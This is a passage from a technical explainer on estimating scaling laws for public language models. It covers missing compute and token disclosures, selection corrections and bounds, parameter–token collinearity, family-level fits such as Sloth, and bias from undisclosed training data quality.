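Zhang and colleagues then evaluated about 2,400 open-weight models released between April 2024 and March 2026 that were missing from the leaderboard. The results, published as PROTEUS-2K, directly test whether the leaderboard had left out better models. The old curves stayed above the best new scores on most benchmarks. The main exceptions were in mathematics, where the upper boundary rose mostly among high-compute models.

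The test is encouraging, but its models are not a random sample of those the leaderboard missed. The team picked the models with the most likes on Hugging Face, where developers share open models, and added recent releases from well-known companies by hand. Their breakdown by base model covers only 1,346 of the models, and at least three-quarters of those come from base models released in 2024 or earlier, so most of the evidence concerns new versions of old models. The test also would not detect a curve that was too high.

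A fit to the average describes a typical released model, including careless fine-tunes and models built for other purposes. A fit to the upper edge is more useful to a developer that expects to do its post-training well and wants to know how much compute it needs.

The upper edge is also less sensitive to missing weak models. In the six-model example, a line through the better model at each level of compute has a slope of 0.8, and removing scores below −0.6 doesn't change it. Missing strong models are a more serious problem, because leaving out scores above 0.2 reduces the slope of a line through the best remaining models to 0.30.

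Leaving models out can make the estimated 98th percentile too high or too low. If developers never release the worse half of their models at a given level of compute, the 98th percentile of released models is the 99th percentile of all models. If the best 5% are closed models with unknown compute, the 98th percentile of the rest is about the 93rd percentile overall. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their curve describes the models they observed, and that the true edge could be higher if a very efficient family is underrepresented.

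The number of models also exaggerates how much evidence there is. In the leaderboard's last period, the base models with at least ten versions accounted for 1,115 entries but numbered only 17. Llama 3 8B alone had 197 versions, all with the same recorded compute. Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, studies how much grouped observations reveal about a high cutoff, such as a 98th percentile. Grouping multiplies the variance of the share below the cutoff by:

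1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the group size and ρ measures how often members of a group fall on the same side of the cutoff. When groups vary in size, m is an average that gives more weight to large groups, about 114 for these 17 base models. If ρ were only 0.05, the 1,115 models would be equivalent to about 170 independent ones. This is a rough guide because the formula is for a single cutoff, not a curve, and assumes that group size is unrelated to the scores, but people probably make more versions of good base models.

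Leaving models out on purpose can be harmless if the choice depends on the inputs to the fit. Zhang and colleagues designed a procedure that uses models' compute and size to choose which ones to evaluate, so as to cover the whole range of compute. It produced nearly the same curves as evaluating every model, at about 20% of the full evaluation cost, and at about 5% on GPQA and MuSR.

### Weighting the models that remain

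Inverse-probability weighting keeps only the complete cases but counts some more than others. Each model's weight is one divided by the estimated probability that a model like it has complete data. *Combining Multiple Imputation and Inverse-Probability Weighting* explains that these weights make the complete cases representative of the whole sample.

In Costa's sample, 8 of the 27 closed systems have compute estimates, so each of those 8 would count as 27/8, or about 3.4 systems. Each open-weight system would count as one. The weighted total would then be 62, with closed and open systems in their original proportions.

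This works if values are missing at random given the variables used to calculate the weights, meaning that the eight closed systems resemble the other 19 in everything that affects the result once those variables are accounted for. Adding release date to the variables would make this assumption more believable, but it would also show that weighting cannot account for the closed systems from 2026, because none of them has a compute estimate. The five-model example has the same problem, because no efficient developer discloses its compute.

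### Modelling the decision to disclose

A selection model tries to correct for unrecorded differences by describing scores and disclosure together. The best-known version comes from the economist James Heckman, and *Bayesian Robust Inference of Sample Selection Using Selection-t Models* (2014) sets it out as two equations. Applied to language models, they are:

logit(score) = a + bX + ε

willingness to disclose = t + η

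X is log compute, and t depends on recorded characteristics of the model and its developer. The developer discloses when the second line is above zero. The two error terms, ε and η, follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. Among the models with disclosed compute, the expected logit is then:

a + bX + ρ × σ × λ(t)

The standard deviation of ε is σ, and that of η is fixed at 1. The correction λ(t) is the height of the normal curve at t divided by the probability of disclosure. It is 0.20 when 90% of developers disclose, 0.80 when half do and 1.75 when 10% do.

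Suppose more efficient developers are more secretive, with ρ = −0.5 and σ = 0.5 logits. Disclosed models score 0.05 logits below the overall line when 90% of developers disclose, and 0.44 below it when 10% do. If disclosure falls from 90% to 10% over a hundredfold increase in compute, a complete-case fit gives a slope of about 0.6 when the true slope is 0.8. Including λ(t) in the regression would recover the true slope if all the assumptions were right.

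The method works best with a variable that affects disclosure but has no separate effect on scores. Without one, the correction depends heavily on the assumed shape of the error distribution. *Point-Identifying Semiparametric Sample Selection Models with No Excluded Variable* (2025) notes that such variables are often impossible to find, and proposes a model that uses other assumptions instead. For language models, a change in disclosure rules might be such a variable. But newer models are subject to newer rules and also tend to be more efficient, so the forecaster would have to separate the effect of the rule from that of the date.

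Upper-edge fits can also be corrected for missing models. *Fast Algorithms for Quantile Regression with Selection* (2024) describes a statistical model by Arellano and Bonhomme that converts the desired percentile of all scores into the corresponding percentile of observed scores. If developers released only the better-scoring half of their models, the 98th percentile of all models would be the 96th percentile of the released ones, so the forecaster should fit the 96th percentile. The correct shift depends on how strongly disclosure is related to performance, which the statistical model must estimate.

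### Bounds without assumptions about disclosure

When no assumption about disclosure is believable, a forecaster can report the full range of slopes that the missing values allow. In the five-model example, suppose the scores of the two undisclosed models are known but their compute is uncertain. If each compute estimate could be too high or too low by up to a factor of about three (half a power of ten), the pooled slope could be anywhere from 0.84 to 1.14. If the compute of each could be anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, the range widens to 0.40 to 1.23. These ranges reflect only the uncertainty in the missing compute values, not sampling error.

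*Sharp Identification for Regressions with Interval-Observed and Missing Covariates* (Fankhauser and Peled, 2026) presents a general method for finding all the coefficients consistent with the observed data, the reported intervals and the chosen form of the regression. The method treats an exact value as an interval of zero width and a missing value as an interval that covers the whole possible range, so one analysis can combine exact token counts, rough estimates and missing entries.

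Their main application examines students' impatience and whether they finished high school on time, using a survey that recorded impatience only as a range. Using the midpoint of each range gave an effect of −0.086, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.152 to −0.020. Allowing any value within the ranges widened the confidence interval to −0.226 to 0.020, so the data could no longer rule out an effect of zero. An older method that also makes no assumption about the missing values gave an interval from −0.396 to 0.403, which is too wide to be useful.

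Other bounds are narrower because they assume more. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) discusses a well-known result that assumes the interval gives no further information about the outcome once the true input is known. When values are missing altogether, this amounts to assuming they are missing at random, which forecasters are usually trying to avoid.

For public language models, the width of the bounds depends mainly on what developers disclose. The middle band in the EU's public summaries is so wide that it would barely narrow the range of slopes. Published hardware time would narrow the range much more.

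### Refitting under several exclusion rules

The easiest check is to fit the curve several times, leaving out different models each time. *IPMAN* (2026) describes the general approach, multiverse analysis, which repeats an analysis on every dataset that reasonable data-processing choices would produce. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) used it in AI evaluation to estimate how the software around a model affects its safety scores. It repeated the estimate under 18 combinations of choices, including which benchmarks to leave out, whether to drop particular models and how to treat answers that the study's software couldn't read.

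A forecaster fitting a capability scaling law could exclude models with speculative compute estimates, keep only one version of each base model, or leave out each developer in turn. Exclusions based on scores should be grouped separately, because they can bias the slope even when the data are perfect. In the six-model example, fitting all the models and dropping the lowest-compute pair both give a slope of 0.80, while the three rules based on scores give 0.53, 0.53 and 0.30. The average of all five slopes, 0.59, is not useful. *IPMAN* similarly argues that researchers should look at which choices change the result, instead of counting how many versions of the analysis are statistically significant.

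Even with a fixed set of models, several curves may fit the data about equally well. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched for loss laws that fitted controlled training runs at least as well as the standard fitting procedure did. On four published datasets, they extrapolated these laws to 300 times the largest training compute. The laws' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Part of this difference arose because the standard procedure failed to find the best fit, but in an artificial example, the estimates from two laws within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75. For each exclusion rule, a forecaster should therefore report the range of predictions from all the curves that fit about equally well.

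## Separating the effects of parameters, tokens and model family

When all the models in a family share a token count, a constant fitted for that family can absorb an error in the count. But because those models all trained on the same number of tokens, they provide no evidence about the effect of extra tokens.

### The Llama 2 example

Suppose a dataset lists 1 trillion training tokens for the three released Llama 2 models, instead of the true 2 trillion:

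| Model | True log10 C | Recorded log10 C | MMLU score | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 22.92 | 22.62 | 45.3% | −0.19 |
| 13B | 23.19 | 22.89 | 54.8% | 0.19 |
| 70B | 23.92 | 23.62 | 68.9% | 0.80 |

Every recorded value is 0.30 too low, and the slope is 0.95 either way. Only the intercept changes, from −21.9 to −21.6. Splitting log C into its parts shows why:

logit(score) = [a + b × log10(6D)] + b × log10(N)

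Everything in the square brackets is the same for all three models, so the fit treats it as one number. The prediction for a 140-billion-parameter model trained on the same data is therefore 75% whether the token count is right or wrong. The error matters if a forecaster enters the correct 2 trillion tokens for the new model but leaves the old models at 1 trillion, because the prediction is then 80% instead of 75%.

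Now give parameters and tokens their own slopes:

logit(score) = a + b_N × log10(N) + b_D × log10(D)

D is the same for every Llama 2 model, so a + b_D × log10(D) is again a single number. The three scores fit a b_D of 0 as well as a b_D of 2. Calling 0.95 the slope "in compute" assumes that tokens help as much as parameters, which can't be tested with the Llama 2 scores.

Llama 4 Scout and Maverick have the same number of active parameters and different token counts, but Maverick also has far more total parameters. A difference in their scores could therefore come from either the token counts or the total parameters.

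### Why parameters and tokens are hard to separate

Some developers keep the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed instead. Cerebras trained its Cerebras-GPT models, which have 111 million to 13 billion parameters, on 20 tokens per parameter. In such a family, log D equals log N plus a constant, so the slope in log N is b_N + b_D. If the true values of b_N and b_D are both 0.8, a tenfold increase in parameters raises the score by 0.8 logits in a family like Llama 2 and by 1.6 in a family like Cerebras-GPT.

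Inputs that move together in this way are collinear. Pooling many families helps only to the extent that N and D vary separately. If log N and log D have the same spread and a correlation of r, the standard error of b_N − b_D is larger than that of b_N + b_D by a factor of:

√((1 + r)/(1 − r))

In a linear regression on standardized log parameter and token counts with correlation r, the standard error of the difference between the two coefficients is √((1+r)/(1−r)) times that of their sum. This ratio is 1.7 for a correlation of 0.5, 4.4 for 0.9 and 14 for 0.99. A fit can therefore estimate the combined effect of parameters and tokens well but their separate effects poorly, even if every token count is exact. Adding a constant for each family usually makes the separate effects harder to estimate, because token counts vary mostly between families and the constants remove that variation.

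A loss law such as the one from Hoffmann and colleagues has almost the same problem. With the corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues and 20 tokens per parameter, the penalties for finite parameters and finite data are 0.357 and 0.356 for a model with 1 billion parameters, and 0.072 and 0.066 for one with 100 billion. Because the two penalties shrink at nearly the same rate, runs at this ratio reveal their sum but very little about each one.

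### How wide a range of ratios a fit needs

Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, worked out how much variety is enough. Suppose a team trains models of several sizes at each of several ratios k of tokens to parameters. To leading order, the fit can estimate the two scale constants, A and B, reasonably well if:

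variance of k^(−β) ≥ (1 + mean of k^(−2β))² / κ

In the loss law, β is the exponent on tokens. The condition number compares how well the data determine the best- and worst-estimated combinations of A and B, and κ is its largest acceptable value. The team uses κ = 100 as its standard.

With β = 0.28, tokens-per-parameter ratios of 20 and 400 pass because their variance, 0.0151, exceeds the threshold of 0.0123. Ratios of 20 and 100 fail because their variance is 0.0061, below the threshold of 0.0128. A single ratio always fails, since its variance is zero. The formula is only a screen, and a design that fails it can still be usable. For ratios of 20 and 100 at the team's own model sizes, an exact calculation gives an acceptable condition number of 80.

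A wide range of token-to-parameter ratios is not enough to separate the effects of parameters and tokens. Llama 2's ratios run from 29 to 286 tokens per parameter, but all three models were trained on the same number of tokens. The penalty for finite data is therefore the same for each, and fitting these models can't separate it from the irreducible loss. The condition on the range of ratios applies to designs in which model size and ratio vary separately.

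Kricheli and colleagues applied the test to 24 published designs, of which 11 passed. The design by Hoffmann and colleagues passed easily. Three of the 13 that failed used only one ratio.

The team also trained about 1,900 small models, with 5 million to 77 million parameters, to compare two ways of choosing runs. One used 12 fixed ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter. The other crossed 10 model sizes with 12 dataset sizes, so the ratio varied freely. On the runs used for fitting, the fixed-ratio fit explained more of the variation in loss than the grid fit (98.5% against 95.3%), but it explained less on held-out runs (83.7% against 93.2%).

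The grid had the lower held-out error in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons across four loss laws and five text collections. Those comparisons reuse the same training runs with different starting points for the fitting software, so they amount to far fewer than 1,500 independent tests. The grid also had the lower average error in 49 of the 50 combinations of law, text collection and training epoch, which is a better measure of how general the result is.

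The choice of design can greatly change the recommended model size. On Wikipedia text, the fixed-ratio fit implied that the best model size grows with compute C as C^0.36, while the grid fit implied C^0.68. For a hundredfold increase in compute, the best model would be 5 times larger under the first fit and 23 times larger under the second.

These ratios are far below those of most public models. In a preliminary test with ratios of 10 to 15, the grid did better in only 19 of 30 comparisons, which could be due to chance.

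Kricheli and colleagues then reanalysed ten public releases of training losses from nine studies. Five of the releases contained a total of 984 fully trained runs. From each release, the team drew equal-sized subsets with and without fixed ratios and tested them on the same held-out runs. At the standard threshold, the subsets without fixed ratios had no advantage, winning 47% of the pairs in those five releases and 50% in all ten. They won 53% to 76% of the pairs where only they met the threshold, but this mostly happened after the team relaxed the threshold at least a hundredfold.

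In the five fully trained releases, the relative error of fixed-ratio subsets rose by 40% for each tenfold increase in the other subsets' advantage in coverage. Across all ten releases, the rise was only 4%, and its interval included zero. No subset from the five releases met the standard threshold at 1 billion parameters or more, so the theory remains largely untested at the sizes that matter for public-model fits. The experiments also measured pretraining loss rather than benchmark scores.

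Regardless of these mixed results, runs at a single ratio of tokens to parameters can't show whether parameters or tokens matter more. This ambiguity can spoil a forecast if the new model's ratio is far from the ratios in the data.

### One curve, separate curves or shared slopes

Model families add a third effect to separate, because two families with the same N and D can still score differently. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, describe the earlier approaches to this problem as either too restrictive or too flexible. They write the score on a benchmark as:

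score = γ + (1 − γ) × σ(α + β × log C)

Here σ is a sigmoid and γ is the score from guessing. The approaches differ in how they treat α and β:

| Approach | α | β | Models needed from a new family |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled curve | Same for all families | Same for all families | None |
| Shared slope | One per family | Same for all families | One |
| Separate curves | One per family | One per family | At least two |

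David Owen's 2024 study of benchmark predictability fitted one curve to all model families pooled together, which works for a developer that has released nothing yet but ignores differences in training recipe. Ruan and colleagues gave each family its own intercept and slope, which is more realistic but gives poor estimates for families with few models.

Llama 2 shows how poor a slope estimated from two models of similar size can be. A line through the logits of the 7B and 13B models' MMLU scores has a slope of 1.42 per tenfold increase in parameters and predicts 77% for the 70B model, which scored 69%. Fitting the same two models with a borrowed slope of 0.8 predicts 67%. The borrowed slope is a little low for Llama 2, since all three models together give 0.95, but it is much closer than 1.42. If each score has a random error of 0.1 logits, a slope estimated from two models that differ by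 a factor of two in size has a standard error of 0.47.

### Sloth

Sloth combines shared slopes with the idea that a few underlying skills explain most benchmark scores. (The name is a pronunciation of SSLaws, for Skills Scaling Laws.) Each family has its own constant for each skill, while the effects of parameters and tokens are the same for every family:

skill = family constant + β1 × log N + β2 × log D + β3 × log N × log D

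Economists call this formula a translog production function and use it to describe how firms turn inputs into output. With the product term, the benefit of extra parameters can rise or fall as training tokens increase. If β1 = β2 and β3 = 0, the formula reduces to a fit on compute alone.

Each benchmark score then depends on a weighted sum of the skills:

score = γ + (1 − γ) × σ(weighted sum of skills + benchmark constant)

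The basic version fixes γ at the guessing level and uses an ordinary sigmoid for σ. The full version estimates γ and uses a small neural network to learn a separate curve for each benchmark. Maia Polo and colleagues constrain the network so that a higher weighted sum never lowers the score.

Because its benchmarks share skills, Sloth has far fewer constants than a separate compute fit for each benchmark with a constant per family. With 12 benchmarks, three skills and 53 families, Sloth has about 230 constants and the separate fits have about 670. A new family adds only three constants to Sloth, and one model tested on several benchmarks can be enough to estimate them.

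The fitting software adjusts all the constants together to minimise the Huber loss, which squares small errors but gives large ones less weight than squaring would. It uses gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the constants in the direction that reduces the loss. This takes seconds on a laptop, but it can settle on a solution that isn't the best, so the team suggests starting from several points.

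The data cover 30 model families, which become 53 in the fit because it counts base and instruction-tuned models separately. The 12 benchmarks come from two versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Version 1 has MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag, WinoGrande, TruthfulQA and GSM8K. Version 2 has IFEval, BBH, MATH Level 5, GPQA, MuSR and MMLU-Pro.

For the main test, Maia Polo and colleagues hid the scores of all but the smallest model in a family, fitted the law to that model and the other families, and predicted the hidden scores. They also removed the family's base models from the data if the family was instruction-tuned, or its instruction-tuned models if it was a base family. The table gives the average error in percentage points. Methods that use skills or components use three of them.

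| Method | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, one pooled curve | 7.8 | 4.9 |
| Compute, family constants and a shared slope | 4.9 | 3.8 |
| N and D, family constants, each benchmark separately | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| Principal components predicted from compute | 6.3 | 5.5 |
| Sloth, basic | 5.3 | 3.8 |
| Sloth, full | 4.2 | 3.5 |

(The principal-component method adapts Ruan and colleagues' observational scaling laws, which summarise many scores in a few numbers.)

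Family constants account for most of full Sloth's improvement over a compute fit. Adding them to the compute fit cuts the error by 2.9 points on version 1 and 1.1 on version 2, and moving to full Sloth cuts it by another 0.7 and 0.3. Separating parameter count from token count without sharing skills reduces the error on one version and increases it on the other, but that method also learns its curves, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the separation.

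The results behind these averages vary widely between benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, Sloth has an error of 3.1 points, compared with 6.8 for the version that treats each benchmark separately. On the two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MATH Level 5, the plain compute fit with family constants does better than Sloth. On TruthfulQA, adding family constants to the compute fit raises the error from 6.4 to 9.0 points.

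Full Sloth's error on version 2 also depends on the number of skills, ranging from 2.9 points with two skills to 4.1 with one. A forecaster who picks the best number after seeing the test results will underestimate the error on new models.

Including the two smallest models from each family in the fit also allowed a comparison between Sloth and curves with a separate slope for each family. The results were similar to those in the main test, so the extra flexibility didn't help with so little data per family.

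Maia Polo and colleagues also tried removing the family constants from Sloth. It still predicted almost as well on some benchmarks. On HellaSwag, for example, the error rose from 4.4 to 4.8 points, which is still below the 5.4 points of a pooled compute curve. Sloth without family constants is therefore a reasonable option for a developer with no earlier models, at least on those benchmarks.

### Whether the separate slopes mean anything

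A law can predict well without correctly separating the effects of parameters and tokens. Maia Polo and colleagues labelled Sloth's three skills "reasoning", "knowledge" and "instruction following", based on the benchmarks that depend most on each. In their fit, reasoning depends mainly on parameters, while knowledge depends strongly on both parameters and tokens.

The calculated best split of compute between parameters and tokens depends on the skill. At 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, it is 31 billion parameters and 0.18 trillion tokens for reasoning, and 0.37 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens for knowledge. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter would give about 17 billion parameters and 0.33 trillion tokens.

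The two answers differ by a factor of 84 in model size, and both token counts are at the limits the team imposed to keep predictions within the range of the data. Without those limits, the recommendations would have been even more extreme. They are unreliable for a developer because they depend on the split between N and D, which public models determine least well.

The team's proof shows that the coefficients are unique, apart from different ways of defining the skills, only if no input is a linear combination of the others. If each family had a single token count, log D would be a linear combination of the family constants, so its effect could not be separated from theirs. The product log N × log D would still vary within families, so β3 could be estimated from how the slope in N changes with token count across families.

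The team included the product term because scores on MMLU-Pro and BBH barely rise with size in Pythia, a family trained on relatively little data, but rise steeply in Qwen2, which trained on much more. Tokens could explain the difference, but so could Qwen2's newer recipe. A family whose models all score near chance would also have a flat line whatever its token count. The product term attributes differences in slope to tokens even when something else causes them.

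### What happens when families have different slopes

Suppose one family has models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters and a true slope of 1.0, while another has models with 7, 14 and 28 billion and a true slope of 0.6. A fit with a shared slope gives more weight to families that cover a wider range of sizes. The first family gets about 11 times the weight of the second, so the shared slope is 0.97. If the 14-billion-parameter model scores 50%, the fit predicts 72% for a model ten times larger in the same family, but the true score is 65%.

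Family constants can't correct this error because they move a line up or down without changing its slope. The error grows with distance from the models in the data, and it may not show up in a test on the next model size up.

Controlled experiments provide evidence that the training data alone can change the slope. In *open-sci-ref-0.02*, Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.13, 0.4, 1.3 and 1.7 billion parameters on nine datasets, using the same architecture, tokenizer and training procedure. With 300 billion training tokens, most datasets kept the same rank at every model size, though the gaps between them widened. MixtureVitae, which includes mathematics, code and instruction data, rose from near the bottom at 0.13 billion parameters to almost level with FineWeb-Edu, a popular set of filtered web text, at 1.7 billion.

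Most of that rise came from two of the 11 tests. At 1.7 billion parameters, the MixtureVitae model scored 39% on MMLU and 49% on CommonsenseQA, against 26% and 21% for the FineWeb-Edu model. On the other nine tests, FineWeb-Edu was still ahead, 64% to 59%. A shared slope may therefore approximate some benchmarks well and others badly, even with the same families.

### Borrowing from other families

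In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025) tested borrowing constants between families on a much larger collection of 485 pretrained models from more than 40 families. They fitted over 1,000 scaling laws, but to loss, not benchmark scores. The five constants in the loss law often differed dramatically between families, which seems to be a reason not to share any of them.

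However, families with a high A also tended to have a high α, and B and β were similarly linked. Three combinations of the five constants explained 99.5% of the variation. Very different constants can therefore describe similar curves, as one would expect from Kricheli and colleagues' analysis, so comparing constants overstates how differently the families scale.

A better test is whether borrowed constants predict well. Choshen and colleagues took the two constants for model size, A and α, from Muennighoff and colleagues' study of repeated data and estimated the rest from a single model size in each family. For OLMo, a fully open family, they predicted the loss of the 7-billion-parameter model from the 1-billion-parameter one with an error below 1%. Borrowing worked acceptably for most families. The clearest exception was T5-Pile, whose architecture differs in having separate parts for reading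 the input and writing the output.

A borrowed curve worked badly for OPT, an older family from Meta, when predicting much larger models. Predictions for the 175-billion-parameter model were off by 37% when extrapolated from the 8.7-billion model, 25% from the 13-billion model and 15% from the 30-billion model. Training the same model twice with different random starting values can change the loss by up to 3.5%, and Choshen and colleagues regard an error of about 4% as the best that a scaling law can usually achieve. Assuming that the large model would be no better than the best smaller one gave an average error of 18% across all families, so a borrowed curve can do worse than that assumption when extrapolated far beyond the data.

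### When token counts are missing for some families

When fitting on compute with a constant for each family, a forecaster can keep a family whose models share an unknown token count by entering any single value for D. The family then helps to estimate the shared slope, but its constant doesn't measure the developer's efficiency.

This no longer works if the fit includes the product of log N and log D, as Sloth does. Suppose the slope in log10(N) is 0.5 + 0.4 × log10(D), with D in trillions. For a family trained on 2 trillion tokens, the slope is 0.62. If the dataset lists 1 trillion, the fit uses 0.50. For a model ten times larger than one that scores 50%, the predicted score then falls from 65% to 62%. If D is known only to be between 1 and 15 trillion, the slope could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.97.

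It also fails if larger models in the family trained on more tokens. If the ratio of tokens to parameters is fixed, a forecaster who assumes a constant D will attribute the effect of extra tokens to extra parameters. Before keeping a family with unknown counts, the forecaster therefore needs some evidence that its models trained on the same amount of data. Processor hours can provide this evidence. If the models run equally efficiently, processor hours should rise in proportion to N when D is constant, and in proportion to N squared when the ratio is fixed.

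Intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, allow a direct estimate of the effect of tokens because N and the recipe stay the same while D changes. They can help even if the developer never published the total token count, provided it states how far through training each checkpoint is. For a checkpoint saved halfway, log10 D equals log10 of the unknown total minus 0.30, and the constant term in the fit absorbs the unknown part.

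Choshen and colleagues found that using checkpoints rather than only final models greatly improved their predictions of loss, but that the earliest checkpoints made the predictions worse. For some families, including OPT and Pythia, leaving out checkpoints from the first 10 billion tokens cut the error from above 15% to between 4% and 10%. A checkpoint also differs somewhat from a model trained to completion on fewer tokens, because developers usually lower the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) towards the end of training, which improves the final score. A slope estimated from checkpoints may partly reflect that schedule.

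### When one weak model sets the slope

Even with perfect token counts, a single odd model can distort a small family's slope. Choshen and colleagues found that including the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model made predictions for larger Pythia models worse. They tried to identify such models by leaving out each size in turn and seeing which was hardest to predict from the rest. But in 58% of cases, removing the hardest model to predict gave a larger error on the real target than removing any other. They recommend using at least five models, which many public families don't have.

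Nezhurina and colleagues give an example of how a weak small model could make a family's scaling look impressive. EuroLLM-1.7B, a multilingual European model, took 4.1 × 10^22 FLOP to train and averages 52% on their 11 tests. Their own model of the same size, trained on FineWeb-Edu with a thirteenth of the compute, averages 57%. Their best model, trained on Nemotron-CC-HQ with a quarter of EuroLLM's compute, averages 67%.

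Suppose a larger model in the same family as EuroLLM-1.7B used ten times the compute and averaged 70%. The slope between the two would be 0.77 logits per tenfold increase in compute. If EuroLLM-1.7B had scored 57%, the slope would be 0.57, and if it had scored 67%, only 0.14. The larger model scores 70% in all three cases, but a forecaster who extended the steepest line would predict a much higher score for the next model than one who extended the flattest.

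EuroLLM may score low because the tests are mostly in English and its training was divided between many languages. Nezhurina and colleagues don't try to isolate the cause. For a scaling fit, the useful check is to compare the smallest model in a family with other models that used similar compute. If it scores far below them, part of the family's slope probably comes from the larger models recovering from a poor start.

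## How undisclosed training data affects the fit

Two models with the same number of parameters and training tokens can score very differently if they trained on different text. Developers that publish a token count often keep the data mix secret, so most public-model fits leave data quality out. This omission adds only scatter if small and large training runs use equally good data on average. Otherwise, the fitted slope on compute includes part of the effect of data quality.

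### Omitted-variable bias

Suppose scores depend on both compute and data:

logit(score) = a + b × X + g × Q + scatter

X is log10 C, Q measures how well the training data suit the benchmark, and g is the gain in logits for each unit of Q. A forecaster who doesn't know Q fits the scores against X alone, and the expected slope is then:

b + g × d, where d = cov(X, Q) / var(X)

The quantity d is the average rise in Q for each tenfold increase in compute. The extra term, g × d, is the omitted-variable bias. Unlike attenuation, it can go in either direction.

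The bias raises the slope if the developers with the most compute also have the best data, which is plausible because both cost money. It lowers the slope if developers prepare especially good data for small models. For instance, Microsoft's early Phi models (1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters) and Hugging Face's SmolLM models (at most 1.7 billion) trained on synthetic data. The table shows both cases for a true slope of 0.8, with differences in data worth up to 0.4 logits.

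| Training compute (FLOP) | Equal data | Better data for larger models | Better data for smaller models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 17% | 17% | 23% |
| 10^23 | 31% | 35% | 35% |
| 10^24 | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| Fitted slope | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The logits lie exactly on the fitted line in every column, so a close fit is no evidence that the slope is right. Suppose a developer trains a new model on the same data as the largest one, but with 100 times the compute. If larger models had the better data, the fit would predict 92% and the new model would score 88%. If smaller models had it, the fit would predict 77% and the new model would score 83%.

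Fitting a separate constant for each model family removes the bias if all the family's models were trained on the same data, but not if the developer improved the data between model sizes.

### How far data choice alone can move a score

Controlled experiments give the best idea of how large the bias could be. For *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a team at Apple trained more than 500 models on different selections of web text, with 53 models per dataset and up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP per model.

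The team's own method selects web pages that resemble benchmark questions. It has three steps:

1. Convert questions from the benchmarks' training sets, and a sample of 10 million web documents, into vectors that place similar texts close together.
2. Rank the documents by their similarity to each question, and give each document the best rank it achieves for any question.
3. Train a simple classifier to recognise the top 10% of documents, apply it to the whole collection, and keep the top-scoring tenth of the tokens.

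On average over ten benchmarks, models trained on the matched text needed 4.7 times less compute than models trained on unfiltered text to reach the same score. They needed 1.8 to 2.8 times less compute than models trained on text selected by the strongest existing filters. The gain over unfiltered text ranged from 1.8 times on WinoGrande, a test of language understanding, to 10.4 times on ARC-Easy, which has school science questions, and was 5.2 times on MMLU.

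Differences of this size can noticeably change a fitted slope. At 0.8 logits per tenfold increase in compute, a multiplier of 4.7 adds 0.54 logits. Suppose a set of public models spans a factor of 1,000 in compute, and the data improve steadily from unfiltered text for the smallest models to matched text for the largest. The fitted slope would be 0.98. If the trend were reversed, with matched text for the smallest models and unfiltered text for the largest, the slope would be 0.62.

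The team also trained 7-billion-parameter models on 1.4 trillion tokens from each of nine datasets. These models have the same N, D and C, but their MMLU scores range from 54.6% to 68.7%. At the slope of 0.95 found in the Llama 2 family, raising the score that much would take about 4.3 times the compute. Leaked test questions could explain a small part of the difference, because the better of the two web collections contains rephrased text, where the team's check for leaks doesn't work. For the other collection, removing leaked questions changed average scores by only 0.2 points.

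However, data quality depends on the benchmark. When the team selected 140 billion tokens to match one benchmark at a time, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 53.0% on MMLU after training on text matched to MMLU, but only 26.2%, close to guessing, after training on text matched to Lambada, which asks for the last word of a passage. Text matched to all ten benchmarks gave the best average on those ten, but did worse than an existing filter on 39 other tests (44.2% against 46.3%). The omitted variable Q, and therefore the bias, is different for every benchmark.

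The best selection also depends on compute. The share of the collection worth keeping rose from about 3% of tokens at 10^20 FLOP to about 30% at 10^23, roughly in line with:

percentage kept = 4 × 10^−5 × C^0.25

Developers that all choose their data well would therefore use narrower data for small models than for large ones, so data and compute would be related even if all developers were equally skilled.

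These multipliers may not fully apply to the largest public models. The analysis assumes an unlimited supply of text, but the best tenth of one collection is only 630 billion tokens, far less than a large modern model is trained on. The team also used only English text and didn't check whether the gains persist after post-training.

### What published data mixes add to a prediction

A forecaster can try to reduce the bias by including in the fit whatever developers disclose about their data. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) did this in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* for 92 open models released between 2019 and 2024, with up to 110 billion parameters. They included only dense transformer base models trained from scratch. Parameter count (N) and training token count (D) both had to be public, so theirs is a complete-case fit.

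For each model, they recorded details of the architecture and the shares of web text, code, books, reference works, academic writing and English in the training data. They then predicted benchmark scores with XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. They started with N and D alone, repeatedly added the feature that most reduced the prediction error, and stopped when no feature helped. They measured the error by repeatedly fitting to two-thirds of the models and predicting the rest.

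The table gives the average error in percentage points on five of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Log-linear fit to N and D | Trees with N and D | Trees with extra features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambada | 9.6 | 9.5 | 6.9 |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 8.6 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| GSM8K | 11.0 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 4.9 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| MMLU, with five worked examples | 8.4 | 4.0 | 3.5 |

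Across all benchmarks, the extra features cut the error by about 3% to 28% compared with trees that used only N and D. On MMLU and GSM8K, replacing the log-linear fit with trees helped far more than adding features did. Many of the models score near chance on these two tests, and a straight line can't fit that flat region.

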